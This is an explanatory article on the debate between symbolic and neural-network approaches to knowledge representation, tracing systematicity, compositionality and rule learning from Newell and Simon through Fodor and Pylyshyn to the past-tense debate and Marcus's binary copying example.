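# Symbols and neural networks: the debate over knowledge representation, compositionality and explanation

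## What does it mean to represent knowledge in symbols or in a neural network?

Knowledge representation is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with how a machine stores and uses what it knows. Since the 1950s, researchers have worked mainly in two traditions. A symbolic system, or classical architecture, stores knowledge as discrete expressions built from parts and applies rules to the form of those expressions. A neural network stores knowledge as the strengths of the connections among many simple units, which are numbers that a training procedure gradually adjusts. Connectionism is the view that such learning networks are the best models of thought and knowledge. Since the 1980s, philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists have argued about whether a network can capture a structured relation, such as who did what to whom, or only approximate it.

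One small fact is enough to show the difference: Ann teaches Bill.

### The fact in symbols

In the notation of logic the fact is teaches(Ann, Bill). There are three symbols, and their order carries the roles, so teaches(Bill, Ann) is a different fact. Suppose the system also holds works_at(Ann, Hillside) and this rule:

if teaches(x, y) and works_at(x, s), then attends(y, s)

The program searches its store for anything of the form teaches(x, y) and finds teaches(Ann, Bill). It temporarily links x to Ann and y to Bill, which computer scientists call variable binding. It then looks for works_at(Ann, s), finds Hillside, and adds attends(Bill, Hillside) to the store. The program would handle any other pair of names in the same way, including names just added to the store.

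Symbolic systems represent knowledge in several ways. Some consist mostly of if-then rules like the one above. Logic adds words such as "not", "all" and "some", together with rules of inference that draw only true conclusions from true premises. A semantic network is a diagram in which nodes stand for things and labelled arrows stand for relations. An arrow marked "teaches" might run from Ann to Bill, and one marked "is a" from Ann to "teacher". The program reasons by following the arrows. A frame is like a form with blanks. The frame for a teacher has slots for subject, school and pupils, some with default values that a particular case can override. A knowledge base is the collection of facts and rules. Designers usually keep it separate from the general program that reasons over it, so that people can add knowledge without rewriting the program.

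Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest programs of this kind, defined a physical symbol system in their 1975 Turing Award lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976). Such a system contains symbols, which are physical patterns that can occur as parts of larger expressions, and processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if having the expression lets the system affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. The system can interpret an expression if the expression designates a process that the system can carry out. Their empirical hypothesis is that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

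"Sufficient" means that any such system that is big enough can be organised to show general intelligence. "Necessary" means that anything generally intelligent, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be such a system. General intelligence here means the range of intelligence seen in human action, within some limits of speed and complexity.

Newell and Simon's physical symbol system hypothesis concerns how an intelligent system itself is organised. They wrote that it goes far beyond the truism that a universal machine can carry out any computation somebody can specify. On that reading, a generally intelligent neural network with nothing in it that works as a symbol would be evidence against the hypothesis, even if it ran on an ordinary computer, which is a symbol system.

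Newell and Simon called their physical symbol system hypothesis empirical, meaning that it could turn out to be false. They argued that symbol systems are sufficient for intelligence by citing two decades of programs that solved puzzles, scheduled work and played chess. The first chess programs could barely make legal moves, but later ones could play serious amateurs. To argue that symbol systems are also necessary, they cited psychology experiments in which researchers recorded people thinking aloud over a problem, then wrote symbolic programs to reproduce the steps. They also counted the lack of an equally precise rival theory as evidence. That argument weakened ten years later, when neural network researchers offered a rival theory that could also be run on a computer.

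### The fact in a network

A unit in a neural network holds a single number, its activity. Each connection between two units has a weight, positive or negative. In the version that Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, made famous, unit j adds up the activities of the units that feed it, each multiplied by the weight on its connection, and then squashes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

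x_j = Σ_i w_ji · y_i  and  y_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−x_j))

The units are arranged in layers. An input layer takes in the question, an output layer gives the answer, and nobody specifies in advance the activity of the hidden units between them.

To represent "Ann teaches Bill", such a network can have an input unit for each person and each relation, and an output unit for each person. The network represents the fact if switching on the input units for "Ann" and "teaches" turns on only Bill's output unit. Rumelhart and colleagues used this test for facts of the form person, relationship, person.

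The network learns its weights by reducing its error. The training procedure compares each output y with the desired value d and adds up the squared differences, E = ½ Σ (y − d)². It then calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect E, and adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces E. For a weight leading into an output unit, the slope is (y_j − d_j) · y_j(1 − y_j) · y_i. If the Bill unit has activity 0.6 when it should have 1, and the unit feeding it has activity 1, the slope is −0.4 × 0.24 × 1, or −0.096. With a step size of 0.5, the weight rises by 0.048. Hidden units have no desired value, so the procedure passes the error backwards from the output units, which is why it is called backpropagation. A hidden unit's share of the error depends on the errors of the units it feeds and on the weights that connect it to them.

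*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) describes a five-layer neural network trained on facts from two family trees, one English and one Italian. The trees had the same shape and together contained 24 people and 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunt is. The network trained on 100 of the facts for 1,500 passes. It had 576 weights if each layer connected fully to the next. On the four facts held back, it got all four right in one run and three right in another that started from different random weights. Four facts are a small test, and the network could fill in only the second person in a triple of person, relationship and person.

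Of the six hidden units that received the first person's name, one mostly separated the English from the Italians, another tracked generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. None of this information was in the input, which represented every person as equally different from every other. No unit encoded the person's sex, probably because the relationship word already determines the sex of the answer, making this information unnecessary.

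In a distributed representation, a pattern of numbers over many units encodes each item, and each unit helps to encode many items. Its main attraction is that the network generalises automatically. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives the example of a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. The change in weights alters the effects of the chimpanzee pattern and of every similar pattern, so the network's estimate that gorillas like onions also rises. The drawback is that no one can point to where the fact about chimpanzees is. A pattern exists only while it is active, and the weights make it possible to recreate it.

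Roles are harder to represent in a network. If Ann and Bill are alternative patterns over the same units, the network can't easily hold both at once, let alone mark which of them is the teacher. Hinton proposed a separate group of units for each role. But then Ann-as-teacher and Ann-as-pupil are different patterns, and it is unclear what makes them both represent the same person. Hinton raised this objection himself, and proposed that each concept also have one standard pattern, with machinery to translate between it and the role-specific ones. Symbolic notation avoids the problem because the same symbol for Ann appears in both teaches(Ann, Bill) and teaches(Bill, Ann). Much of the later debate grows out of this difference.

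Modern language models still use units, weights and learning from error. A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each into a long list of numbers, and gives a probability for every possible next token. If its training text contains "Ann teaches Bill", training adjusts the weights slightly to make "Bill" more likely after "Ann teaches". Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

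The main addition is attention, the core of the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies one token's query by the key of each token it may draw on, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score for each key. It then converts the scores into shares that sum to 1 and averages the values in those proportions. So in a text that begins "Ann teaches Bill" and ends "Who teaches Bill?", the last position can draw mostly on "Ann". The network computes new shares for every text, while its weights stay fixed once training ends. A language model can therefore get a fact either from its weights or from the text it is processing.

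### How the two traditions took turns

Symbolic research had the better start. In 1956 Newell, Simon and Cliff Shaw had a program that proved theorems in logic, and around 1960 John McCarthy's programming language LISP made symbol structures easy to handle. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, a simple learning network, in 1958. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a perceptron whose detectors each see only a small part of the input cannot determine whether the number of active points is odd or even. Researchers knew that more complex networks did not have such limits, but they had no good way of training them, and interest and funding moved to symbolic work.

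Expert systems, programs that encoded a specialist's knowledge as rules, were prominent in the 1970s and early 1980s. MYCIN, developed at Stanford, used such rules to reason about bacterial infections. Progress towards anything more general then slowed, and connectionists began their argument with the reasons for the slowdown.

One reason was labour, since people had to write the knowledge in by hand. Newell and Simon had already conceded in their lecture that every major new undertaking required a substantial effort of system-building, though they attributed the pace to modest resources. Another reason was brittleness. The rule about Ann's school fails if Ann gives Bill piano lessons at home in the evening, because the system then concludes with full confidence that he attends Hillside. Adding an exception for piano lessons still leaves online tutoring and summer camps unhandled. The Stanford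 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* gives the similar example of defining tigers as large, black and orange cats, which excludes albino tigers. Networks tend to fail more gradually. With noisy input or some units destroyed, their answers get a little worse but are still roughly appropriate.

The frame problem, which has nothing to do with frames in the sense of forms with slots, is deeper. If Ann moves house, a person doesn't stop to ask whether she still teaches Bill or whether Bill still has brown hair. But a system of explicit statements needs some way to settle what an action leaves unchanged, and to ignore the countless things that don't matter. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* (2026), a recent statement of the connectionist position, gives this explosion of possible propositions as a reason generally intelligent symbolic programs proved so hard to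 build.

The stall weakened the evidence for the 1976 hypothesis, because Newell and Simon had relied on a steadily widening range of successes. But none of this refutes the hypothesis. It might still be possible to organise some large symbol system to be intelligent, even if nobody has managed it, and later symbolic systems did learn some of their own rules and reason with exceptions and probabilities.

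In 1986 backpropagation and the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, the connectionists' manifesto, revived interest in neural networks. Hinton and colleagues presented distributed representations as one way of implementing schemes such as semantic networks in parallel hardware, not as an alternative to them. More radical connectionists held that symbolic processing had been a bad guess about the mind. From about 2012 deep learning, which uses networks with many layers trained on large data sets with fast processors, became the dominant approach to image and speech recognition, and language models followed. Several language models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 one found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost ninety years.

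### Three properties that symbols seem to give for free

Compositionality is the property that the meaning of a whole depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are combined. The logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) illustrates with "Caesar conquered Gaul". On his account, "conquered" refers to a function that takes two objects in a given order and returns true or false. Idioms are the usual exception, since the meanings of "pull" and "strings" don't combine to mean "use influence".

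Thinkers show systematicity when being able to think one thing goes with being able to think its rearrangements. For example, anyone who can understand "Ann teaches Bill" can understand "Bill teaches Ann". We would expect this if people build both thoughts from the same parts, but according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, systematicity doesn't by itself entail compositionality.

Productivity is the ability to form and understand an unlimited number of new expressions from a limited stock of parts. For example, people can understand "Ann teaches the man who teaches Bill", "Ann teaches the man who teaches the woman who teaches Bill", and longer sentences of the same kind without having memorised them.

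A symbolic system can have all three almost by construction. For this reason, Fodor and Pylyshyn based their case against connectionism in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) on the combinatorial structure of thought.

### Minds, networks and engineering

People who argue about symbols and networks are often arguing about different things. One claim is that human thinking is the manipulation of symbols. Evidence for or against it has to come from what people find easy, how they learn and where they go wrong.

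The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism points out that a network can do whatever a symbolic processor can, because its units can be wired to mimic a computer's circuits. The dispute about what networks can do is therefore over what they learn from examples and how reliably, and the relevant evidence comes from tests of trained networks.

Another claim is about how AI should be built, which depends on performance, cost and whether anyone can check the result. The mind could be entirely symbolic even if the best AI systems are not, or the other way round.

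*Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, the 2026 essay, shows how easily these claims can be confused. Its thesis is that people aren't born manipulating symbols in the classical sense but learn to with effort, and use written symbols as outside tools. Some of its evidence is about people. In one experiment, participants worked through examples from elementary group theory and then scored near chance on formal questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish errors. The rest of the evidence is about machines, mainly the recent mathematical results of language models. Those results are strong evidence of what networks can do, but they are evidence about human thought only if people and language models reason in similar ways. The essay defends that assumption, but someone who believes in mental symbols need not accept it. There is separate evidence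 on the engineering question. In 2024 Google DeepMind's olympiad system, which searched for proofs in the formal language Lean after people had translated the problems, reached silver-medal level. A year later, a system that reasoned in ordinary language reached gold-medal level. The comparison favours fewer built-in symbols for one kind of task, but it doesn't show how much a network gains from using a proof checker or other symbolic tools.

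## Why did Fodor and Pylyshyn say that neural networks cannot explain thought?

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn published an attack on connectionism in the journal *Cognition*. They accepted that networks could learn, and even that the brain might be one, but they objected that a theory describing the mind only as a network does not explain the most ordinary regularities of thought.

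1. Human thought is productive and systematic. It is also inferentially coherent, meaning that someone who can draw one inference can generally draw others of the same logical form.
2. Symbolic systems lead us to expect these properties, because their expressions have parts and their rules apply to any expression of the right form.
3. Connectionist networks do not lead us to expect them. A network with arbitrary gaps in its abilities is as easy to build as one without.
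4. An adequate theory of the mind has to explain why minds with such gaps do not occur.
5. Connectionists therefore face a dilemma. If their networks contain no symbol structures, they fail to explain thought. If the networks do contain them, they merely implement a symbolic system, and the symbolic theory does the explaining.

Brian McLaughlin, who had worked on the problem with Fodor, restated the dilemma two decades later in *Systematicity redux* (2009). In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) still use it to introduce the debate about what language models can do.

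### Two machines

Fodor and Pylyshyn compared two simple machines that both infer "A" from "A and B". The connectionist machine has a node for "A&B" connected to a node for "A", so that exciting the first node excites the second. The classical machine has a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears on the tape, the machine writes P.

On the tape, the expression "A&B" contains the expression "A", but the node labelled "A&B" has no such part. Its label has parts, but the label is only there for human readers, and the network would run the same way if all the labels were swapped. So the connection doesn't help with "C&D", which needs two more nodes and another connection. The tape machine can already process "C&D" and much longer expressions that have never appeared on its tape.

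Nothing in a network's design prevents gaps in its inferences. It could infer P from "P and Q and R" but not from "P and Q". It could also handle premises with one, three or five parts but fail on those with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn joked about a mind that simplifies only the premises it acquired on Tuesdays.

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought that spreading each idea over many units would not help, because a pattern can cover a thousand units without any part of it meaning anything by itself. They also rejected Hinton's proposal to use a separate pattern for each person in each role. If the patterns for John as agent and John as patient have no part in common, a mind could have one without the other. That would leave unexplained why everyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.

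The device also fails to distinguish some longer thoughts. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" switches on John-as-agent, loves, Mary-as-patient, Bill-as-agent, hates and Sally-as-patient. "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" switches on the same six items. A designer could add more specific items, such as one for being the person who loves Mary, but would then need about as many items as there are sentences. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that English has roughly as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

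### Why a complete list is not an explanation

The older argument for symbols was productivity, people's unlimited capacity for sentences. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, who led the *Parallel Distributed Processing* project, doubted that people have this capacity, since hardly anyone can follow "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that this sentence overloads memory. People have no trouble with "the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat", which also puts clauses inside clauses, and they do better on hard sentences when they have more time or a pencil and paper.

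Fodor and Pylyshyn added that a classical machine can get more memory without any change to its program, just as a person can get more paper, whereas adding units to a network makes it a different network. That was a fair description of the networks of 1988, but it fits current language models less well. A language model can write out intermediate steps and read them back without changing its weights, at least until the text is too long for it to take in at once.

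Fodor and Pylyshyn rested their case on systematicity, which doesn't assume that anyone's capacities are unlimited. They used the comparison of learning a language from an enormous phrase book. A tourist could memorise the entry for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, since one can know the word "cat" and not know "deciduous conifer", but sentences don't. Fodor and Pylyshyn called an imaginary mind whose abilities are unrelated to one another "punctate", and their central claim is that such minds do not exist.

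*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) uses a small example to show what needs explaining. Suppose that all minds of a certain kind speak a language with exactly four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If R means "teaches", a is Ann and b is Bill, then aRb means "Ann teaches Bill". A system that stored this language as a lookup table with four rows would never make a mistake, and that is probably the most efficient way to store it.

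Deleting the row for bRa leaves an equally good lookup table. Four sentences allow 16 different tables, counting the empty one, and nothing about lookup tables favours the complete one. With ten names there would be 100 sentences and about 10^30 possible tables. So if every one of these minds turns out to have the complete set, a lookup table can describe that fact but not explain it. The symbolic analysis does explain it, because it has two names and a relation, and either name can stand on either side.

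Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that the minds might still store their language as a table. But they argue that some level of description has to bring out the pattern, and the table alone doesn't. For the same reason, good behaviour is not enough to answer the 1988 challenge. This is one of their objections to Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni, who announced in 2023 that a trained network had met the challenge.

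A connectionist could promise to build a bRa node into every network that has an aRb node. Fodor and Pylyshyn anticipated this and replied that it only restates the problem, because nature reliably produces systematic minds and a theory should explain how. A more interesting reply is that networks could learn systematicity. Children hear most names on both sides of most verbs, and a learner that treats all names alike would learn both orders together. That would explain systematicity, provided that networks do learn to treat names alike. In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the only known mechanism for pervasive systematicity was a classical one.

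### Do symbolic systems guarantee it?

The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that the challenge also applies to symbolic systems. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) describes his example, a machine whose symbols are John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but not the reverse of any of them. One short rule would be enough to produce this behavior, by putting the names in the order John, Mary, Jane and always writing the earlier name first. The machine is not systematic, even though it is a symbolic system with compositional sentences.

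Giving the machine a grammar that can apply to its own output doesn't solve the problem. Such a grammar guarantees that a machine able to express S can also express "not S" and "not not S", but it doesn't guarantee that one able to express "John loves Mary" can express "Mary loves John".

Aizawa argued that a connectionist who adds an assumption to make networks systematic is in the same position as Ptolemy. Mercury and Venus never appear on the opposite side of the sky from the Sun. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could get this result only by adding a special assumption that tied the two planets' circles to the Sun. In Copernicus's system the two planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so the result follows without an added assumption. But the machine with the three names shows that the classicist also needs an extra assumption, that any name may fill any place.

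Classicists usually answer that symbolic systems are systematic by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate this with a three-place relation, such as "Ann introduced Bill to Claire", written I(a, b, c). The simple rule lets any term fill any place, so the terms a, b and c give 27 expressions. To stop b from coming first, a designer has to sort the terms into two classes, allowing only a in the first place and only b and c in the other two. This longer rule gives four expressions. A symbolic system can therefore have gaps, but a designer has to add restrictions to create them.

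This weakens the claim considerably. The 1988 paper presents systematicity as something a classical mind could hardly lack. The reply from defaults implies only that gaps would be surprising in a classical mind, because they make the rules more complicated. That is a reasonable kind of argument, but a connectionist can use it too. In a transformer, every occurrence of "Ann" starts out as the same list of numbers wherever it appears in the sentence, and the same weights process every position. So a transformer that understood "Ann teaches Bill" but not "Bill teaches Ann" would also be a little surprising. How surprising depends on the effects of training, which nobody can work out from the design.

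According to Goodale and Mascarenhas, Steven Phillips and William Wilson used category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies structures through the mappings between them, to identify exactly which symbolic theories have to be systematic, rather than being so only by default. The standard definition of a product illustrates the approach. A product of two sets must contain exactly one item for every way of choosing one member from each set. If the names a and b can each appear on the left and on the right, the product must have four items. A set without the item for bRa is not a product, because nothing in it matches the choice of b on the left and a on the right. If minds build relational thoughts as products, no mind can be missing one of these combinations.

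The repair answers Aizawa's example by ruling out machines like his. But classicists now have to assume that minds use constructions of this sort, and one can ask why they do, just as one could ask connectionists why all networks should be systematic. Classicists still have an advantage, since one general assumption covers every relation and every set of names, but it is smaller than the one Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed in 1988.

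### Are people systematic?

Fodor and Pylyshyn offered little experimental evidence that people are systematic, because they thought no one could seriously doubt it. They extended the claim to animals, and bet that no one would find an animal that could learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but couldn't learn to pick the one with the triangle larger than the square. They allowed exceptions, including idioms and the English word "and". "John and Mary went to the store" implies that John went to the store, but "John and Mary are friends" doesn't imply "John are friends".

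Connectionists have replied that people are less systematic than this suggests. *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence* gives the example that adults who learn something new in an experiment might agree with the systematic generalisation only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The same essay points out that people let the content of a problem affect their logic. The argument "all insects need oxygen, mice need oxygen, so mice are insects" is plainly invalid. "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" has the same invalid form, but people accept it much more easily because its conclusion is true.

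The 70 to 90 per cent range concerns how people apply a new rule, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument concerned which sentences people can understand in a language they already speak. Adults who apply a laboratory rule inconsistently still understand both "Ann teaches Bill" and "Bill teaches Ann". The insect and rose examples are harder to reconcile with classical theory, which predicts that arguments of the same logical form will generally call on the same abilities because the mind applies the same operation to each. People find one of these two arguments much easier to judge than the other.

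Classicists answer with the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a person knows, and performance is what the person does on a particular occasion, which also depends on memory, attention and mood. Goodale and Mascarenhas remark that someone who once had an unpleasant experience with a man named Bill might react differently to "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" and "Claire introduced Dan to Ed". Nobody would conclude that this person's grammar treats the name Bill specially. Similarly, a person who gets a long addition wrong may still know how to add. On this view, people who accept the argument about roses have the logical competence, but their knowledge of roses interferes with their reasoning. Fodor and Pylyshyn also never claimed that human thought is supremely logical.

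The distinction between competence and performance is sound, but it can become an excuse if we blame every error on performance. We can guard against this by checking whether people make fewer errors when the supposed obstacle is removed, as they do when they can work out a hard sum on paper. By that standard, the case for a systematic human competence is good for understanding sentences and weaker for formal reasoning, where people need years of schooling and still rely on written symbols.

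The same allowance has to apply to machines. Millière and Buckner note that a language model may fail a task for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested, just as it may succeed because it memorised examples. They trace much of the current disagreement to whether the target is the guaranteed competence of an ideal symbol system or the sometimes unsystematic performance of actual people. A network that makes human-like mistakes is a good model of people but a bad model of the ideal. Those who take the ideal as the target need to give some reason to think that people have that competence despite their mistakes.

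### Does the argument also rule out brains?

The philosopher David Chalmers thought Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument proved too much. He set out the objection in *Why Fodor and Pylyshyn Were Wrong* (Chalmers, 1990) and developed it in *Connectionism and compositionality* (Chalmers, 1993). If the argument is correct as it stands, no network can have representations whose meaning depends on their parts. But everyone agrees that engineers could wire up a network to work as a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with a tape, and that a Turing machine can handle structured expressions. The human brain is also rather like a network, and people plainly have structured thoughts. Chalmers concluded that the argument must contain a mistake.

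Fodor and Pylyshyn explicitly said that networks can implement symbolic systems. Chalmers replied that their argument didn't allow for this. He imagined a scientist who claims to prove from first principles that life can't arise on any planet. When someone mentions the Earth, she says she has proved that life arose only here. But her proof made no exception for the Earth, so the Earth refutes it, and any change that allowed for life on Earth might also allow for life on other planets.

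Chalmers thought Fodor and Pylyshyn's error was to generalize from networks with one unit per idea to all networks. If "John", "loves" and "the girl" each have a fixed unit, then switching on all three gives the same state whether John loves the girl or the girl loves John. A network that works as a Turing machine can mark a symbol's role by putting it on different squares of the tape at different times. In a network with distributed representations, the pattern for an item can also vary with its role in the sentence, and Chalmers thought this was how some networks could represent structure without being classical.

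Defenders of the 1988 paper can read it as a claim about representations rather than networks. On this reading, representations need classical parts to support systematic thought, and a network that implements a symbolic system has such parts at a higher level of description. The brain could be such a network, so it is not a counterexample. Fodor and Pylyshyn made a similar point about the VAX, a common computer of the time. Electrically it is a network of elements that switch at a threshold, but at the level where it processes data it is an ordinary symbol-processing computer. Chalmers knew of this reading and thought it begged the question, since the paper gives little reason to believe that only classical parts can support systematic thought.

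He was right that the 1988 argument doesn't show that non-classical networks are incapable of structure, but his objection doesn't remove the need to explain systematicity. Both sides accepted that some networks, namely brains, are systematic, but this doesn't explain what makes them so. The dispute therefore came to depend on whether a network could have structure without running a symbolic program. Fodor and Pylyshyn had seen no serious proposals for such a network. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had made numerous attempts to put structured representations into networks, so the two sides could not be divided over the need for structure. Paul Smolensky, the best-known of those making the attempt, conceded that systematicity takes ingenuity to achieve in a network, and offered a way to achieve it.

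### What "mere" implementation would mean

Fodor and Pylyshyn thought connectionists had four options. They could keep denying that thoughts have parts, but then they could not explain systematicity. They could accept the parts and keep association as the only mental process, which had already failed as a theory of thought when David Hume tried it in the eighteenth century. They could limit networks to statistical inference, which Fodor and Pylyshyn considered a small part of thinking. Or they could offer networks as an account of how brains implement symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not object to this last option, but thought networks would then matter to psychology about as much as biochemistry or quantum mechanics does.

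That comparison holds only if the implementation is exact. A programmer can ignore a computer's electronics because, apart from rare faults, they do what the program requires. If a network follows symbolic rules only approximately, the symbolic description will be wrong in some cases, and a psychologist will have to study the network to find out which cases and why. Such a network would not fit either side of the dilemma.

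*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's 1988 argument set no limit on what a network can be made to implement, so a single systematic network would not contradict it. But a learning method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict their main criticism, because it would supply the mechanism they said was missing. Researchers can find out whether such a method exists by training networks and testing them.

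## Can a neural network learn a rule that holds for every case?

One of the simplest rules of English grammar is to add "-ed" to a verb to form the past tense. Children do this even with verbs they have never heard. Told that a man knows how to wug, they will say that yesterday he wugged. They also learn that "go" becomes "went". The usual explanation was that children know a rule and memorise the exceptions. In 1986 two leading connectionists built a network that learned both kinds of verb without a stored rule, and researchers have argued about it ever since.

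### Walked, went and membled

Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, compared language to a honeycomb. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular shape, but the wax contains no statement of the rule. Their network had 460 input units for the sounds of a verb, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and no hidden units. To fit words of any length into a fixed number of units, they broke each word into overlapping triples of sounds, so "cat" became start-c-a, c-a-t and a-t-end. Each unit stood for a combination of features that such triples can share.

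Rumelhart and McClelland first trained their network on the past tenses of ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through the list, it did well on all ten. They then added 410 more verbs, which raised the share of regular ones from 20 to 80 per cent, and the network began to favour forms like "comed" over the "came" it had already learned. It recovered over the next 190 passes. Children go through a similar dip with irregular verbs.

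Rumelhart and McClelland also tested the network on 86 verbs that were not in its training set. For 48 of the 72 regular ones, the correct past tense was the only strong response. For irregular verbs, it produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", though "clinged" was a strong response too. Its errors included "typted" for "type" and "membled" for "mail".

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Pinker and Prince argued that the model couldn't even represent some words. The Australian language Oykangand has "algal" (straight) and "algalgal" (ramrod straight), which break into the same set of triples. "Slit" and "silt", which have the same sounds in a different order, have no triple in common. They also thought the model's childlike dip came from the sudden change in its training verbs, but surveys of speech to children show no such change.

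They proposed instead a rule that copies the verb's stem and adds "-ed", plus a memory for irregular forms. The memory works by association, perhaps much as a network does, and any form it supplies blocks the rule. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who defended this account, set out the evidence for it in *Relations between Variables* (2003), a chapter of his book *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001). People find "splang" a fairly natural past tense for the invented verb "spling", which resembles "sing" and "ring", but they resist "nast" for "nist". The regular ending seems not to depend on such resemblance, since "ploamphed" sounds as good as "plipped". Even three-year-olds say "You just ringed my finger" when the verb comes from the noun "ring".

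Marcus reviewed 21 networks, including Rumelhart and McClelland's, and found that most of those that turned the sounds of a stem directly into the sounds of a past tense produced blends. One produced forms like "ated" 6.8 per cent of the time and forms like "eated" less than 1 per cent of the time, whereas preschool children do roughly the reverse. Marcus attributed the blends to the lack of an operation for copying a whole stem. The networks had to learn separately for each sound that it usually stays the same, so nothing stopped them from changing the vowel and adding "-ed" as well. Several networks that did better had a built-in copying path, which he counted as a rule.

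Modern networks avoid most of these errors. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a network that reads a verb one sound at a time and can look back at the input as it writes the past tense. It got 98.9 per cent of unseen regular verbs right and 28.6 per cent of unseen irregular ones. Its only mistake on irregular verbs was to regularise them, as in "throwed", and it produced no blends. A rule-learning program got every unseen regular verb right and every irregular one wrong, including those it had trained on.

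A single trained network can learn the English past tense without anyone building in a rule, which many critics had doubted. It is harder to say whether people do it the same way. In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting weights and compared its choices for invented verbs with those of English speakers. For regular forms, the correlation ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 across the 20 networks. Even the pooled results of 50 networks matched people's choices less well than an older model made of many rules, each with its own confidence score.

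That older model doesn't fully support Pinker and Prince either. Its designers, Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, found that people's judgments of regular forms are graded too, with "-ed" sounding more natural on some invented verbs than on others. McClelland and Patterson likewise held that children acquire the regular pattern gradually and that its use is sensitive to a verb's sound and meaning, neither of which a single uniform rule predicts. After 25 years of debate, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) thought it unclear who had won. Transformers haven't ended the argument. Wiemerslage, Dudy and Kann (2022), in *A Comprehensive Comparison of Neural Networks as Cognitive Models of Inflection*, found that transformers may match people better than earlier networks do. But *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) reports that none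 of the transformers tested on an irregular pattern in Spanish verbs generalized it as people do.

Copying remained a weak point. In *Can a Transformer Pass the Wug Test?* (2021), transformers did poorly on words with unfamiliar stems, partly because they had no bias towards copying letters and stems. Adding made-up words to the training set helped in every language tested.

### Why a network can fail to copy a 1

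Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, had already turned this weakness into a general argument. People routinely extend a relationship to cases they have never met. Given "if glork then frum" and "glork", they infer "frum" without knowing what either word means. Marcus's best-known example is even simpler. Here are four inputs with their correct outputs:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
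| 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 | 0000 |

Marcus trained a standard network to copy binary numbers, using only examples that ended in 0. The network had one input unit and one output unit for each digit, with some hidden units in between. Given 1111, it generally answered 1110, whereas nearly everyone shown such examples answers 1111.

The reason is the learning procedure, which changes each weight in proportion to the activity of the unit that the weight leads from. In training, the last input unit is always at 0, so the weights leading out of it keep their random starting values.

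Training only lowers the weights into the last output unit. Suppose that unit has activity 0.5 when its target is 0, and a hidden unit with activity 0.8 feeds it. The slope of the error is (0.5 − 0) × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1, so with a step size of 0.5 the weight falls by 0.05. Every training example has a target of 0 for this unit, so every example pushes its activity down. The other three output units learn to copy, but this doesn't carry over to the last unit, because the formula for updating its weights includes only its own error. When the network is given 1111 after training, the last input unit comes on for the first time and slightly changes the activity of the hidden units. The last output unit still stays near 0, as it now does for almost any pattern of hidden activity.

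As Marcus pointed out, the network's answer is mathematically sound, because the chance of a final 1 in the training data is exactly zero and the network has extended that fact. A network can fail in this way even when its last input unit has often been switched on during training. In another simulation, Marcus trained a network to invert all 16 four-digit binary numbers, turning each 1 into a 0 and each 0 into a 1, and then to copy only the numbers ending in 0. It still couldn't copy 1111.

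A system with an operation over variables represents the identity function as f(x) = x. To find f(1111), it substitutes 1111 for x, regardless of which values of x it has seen before. A computer's copy instruction works this way, doing the same thing to every digit at once.

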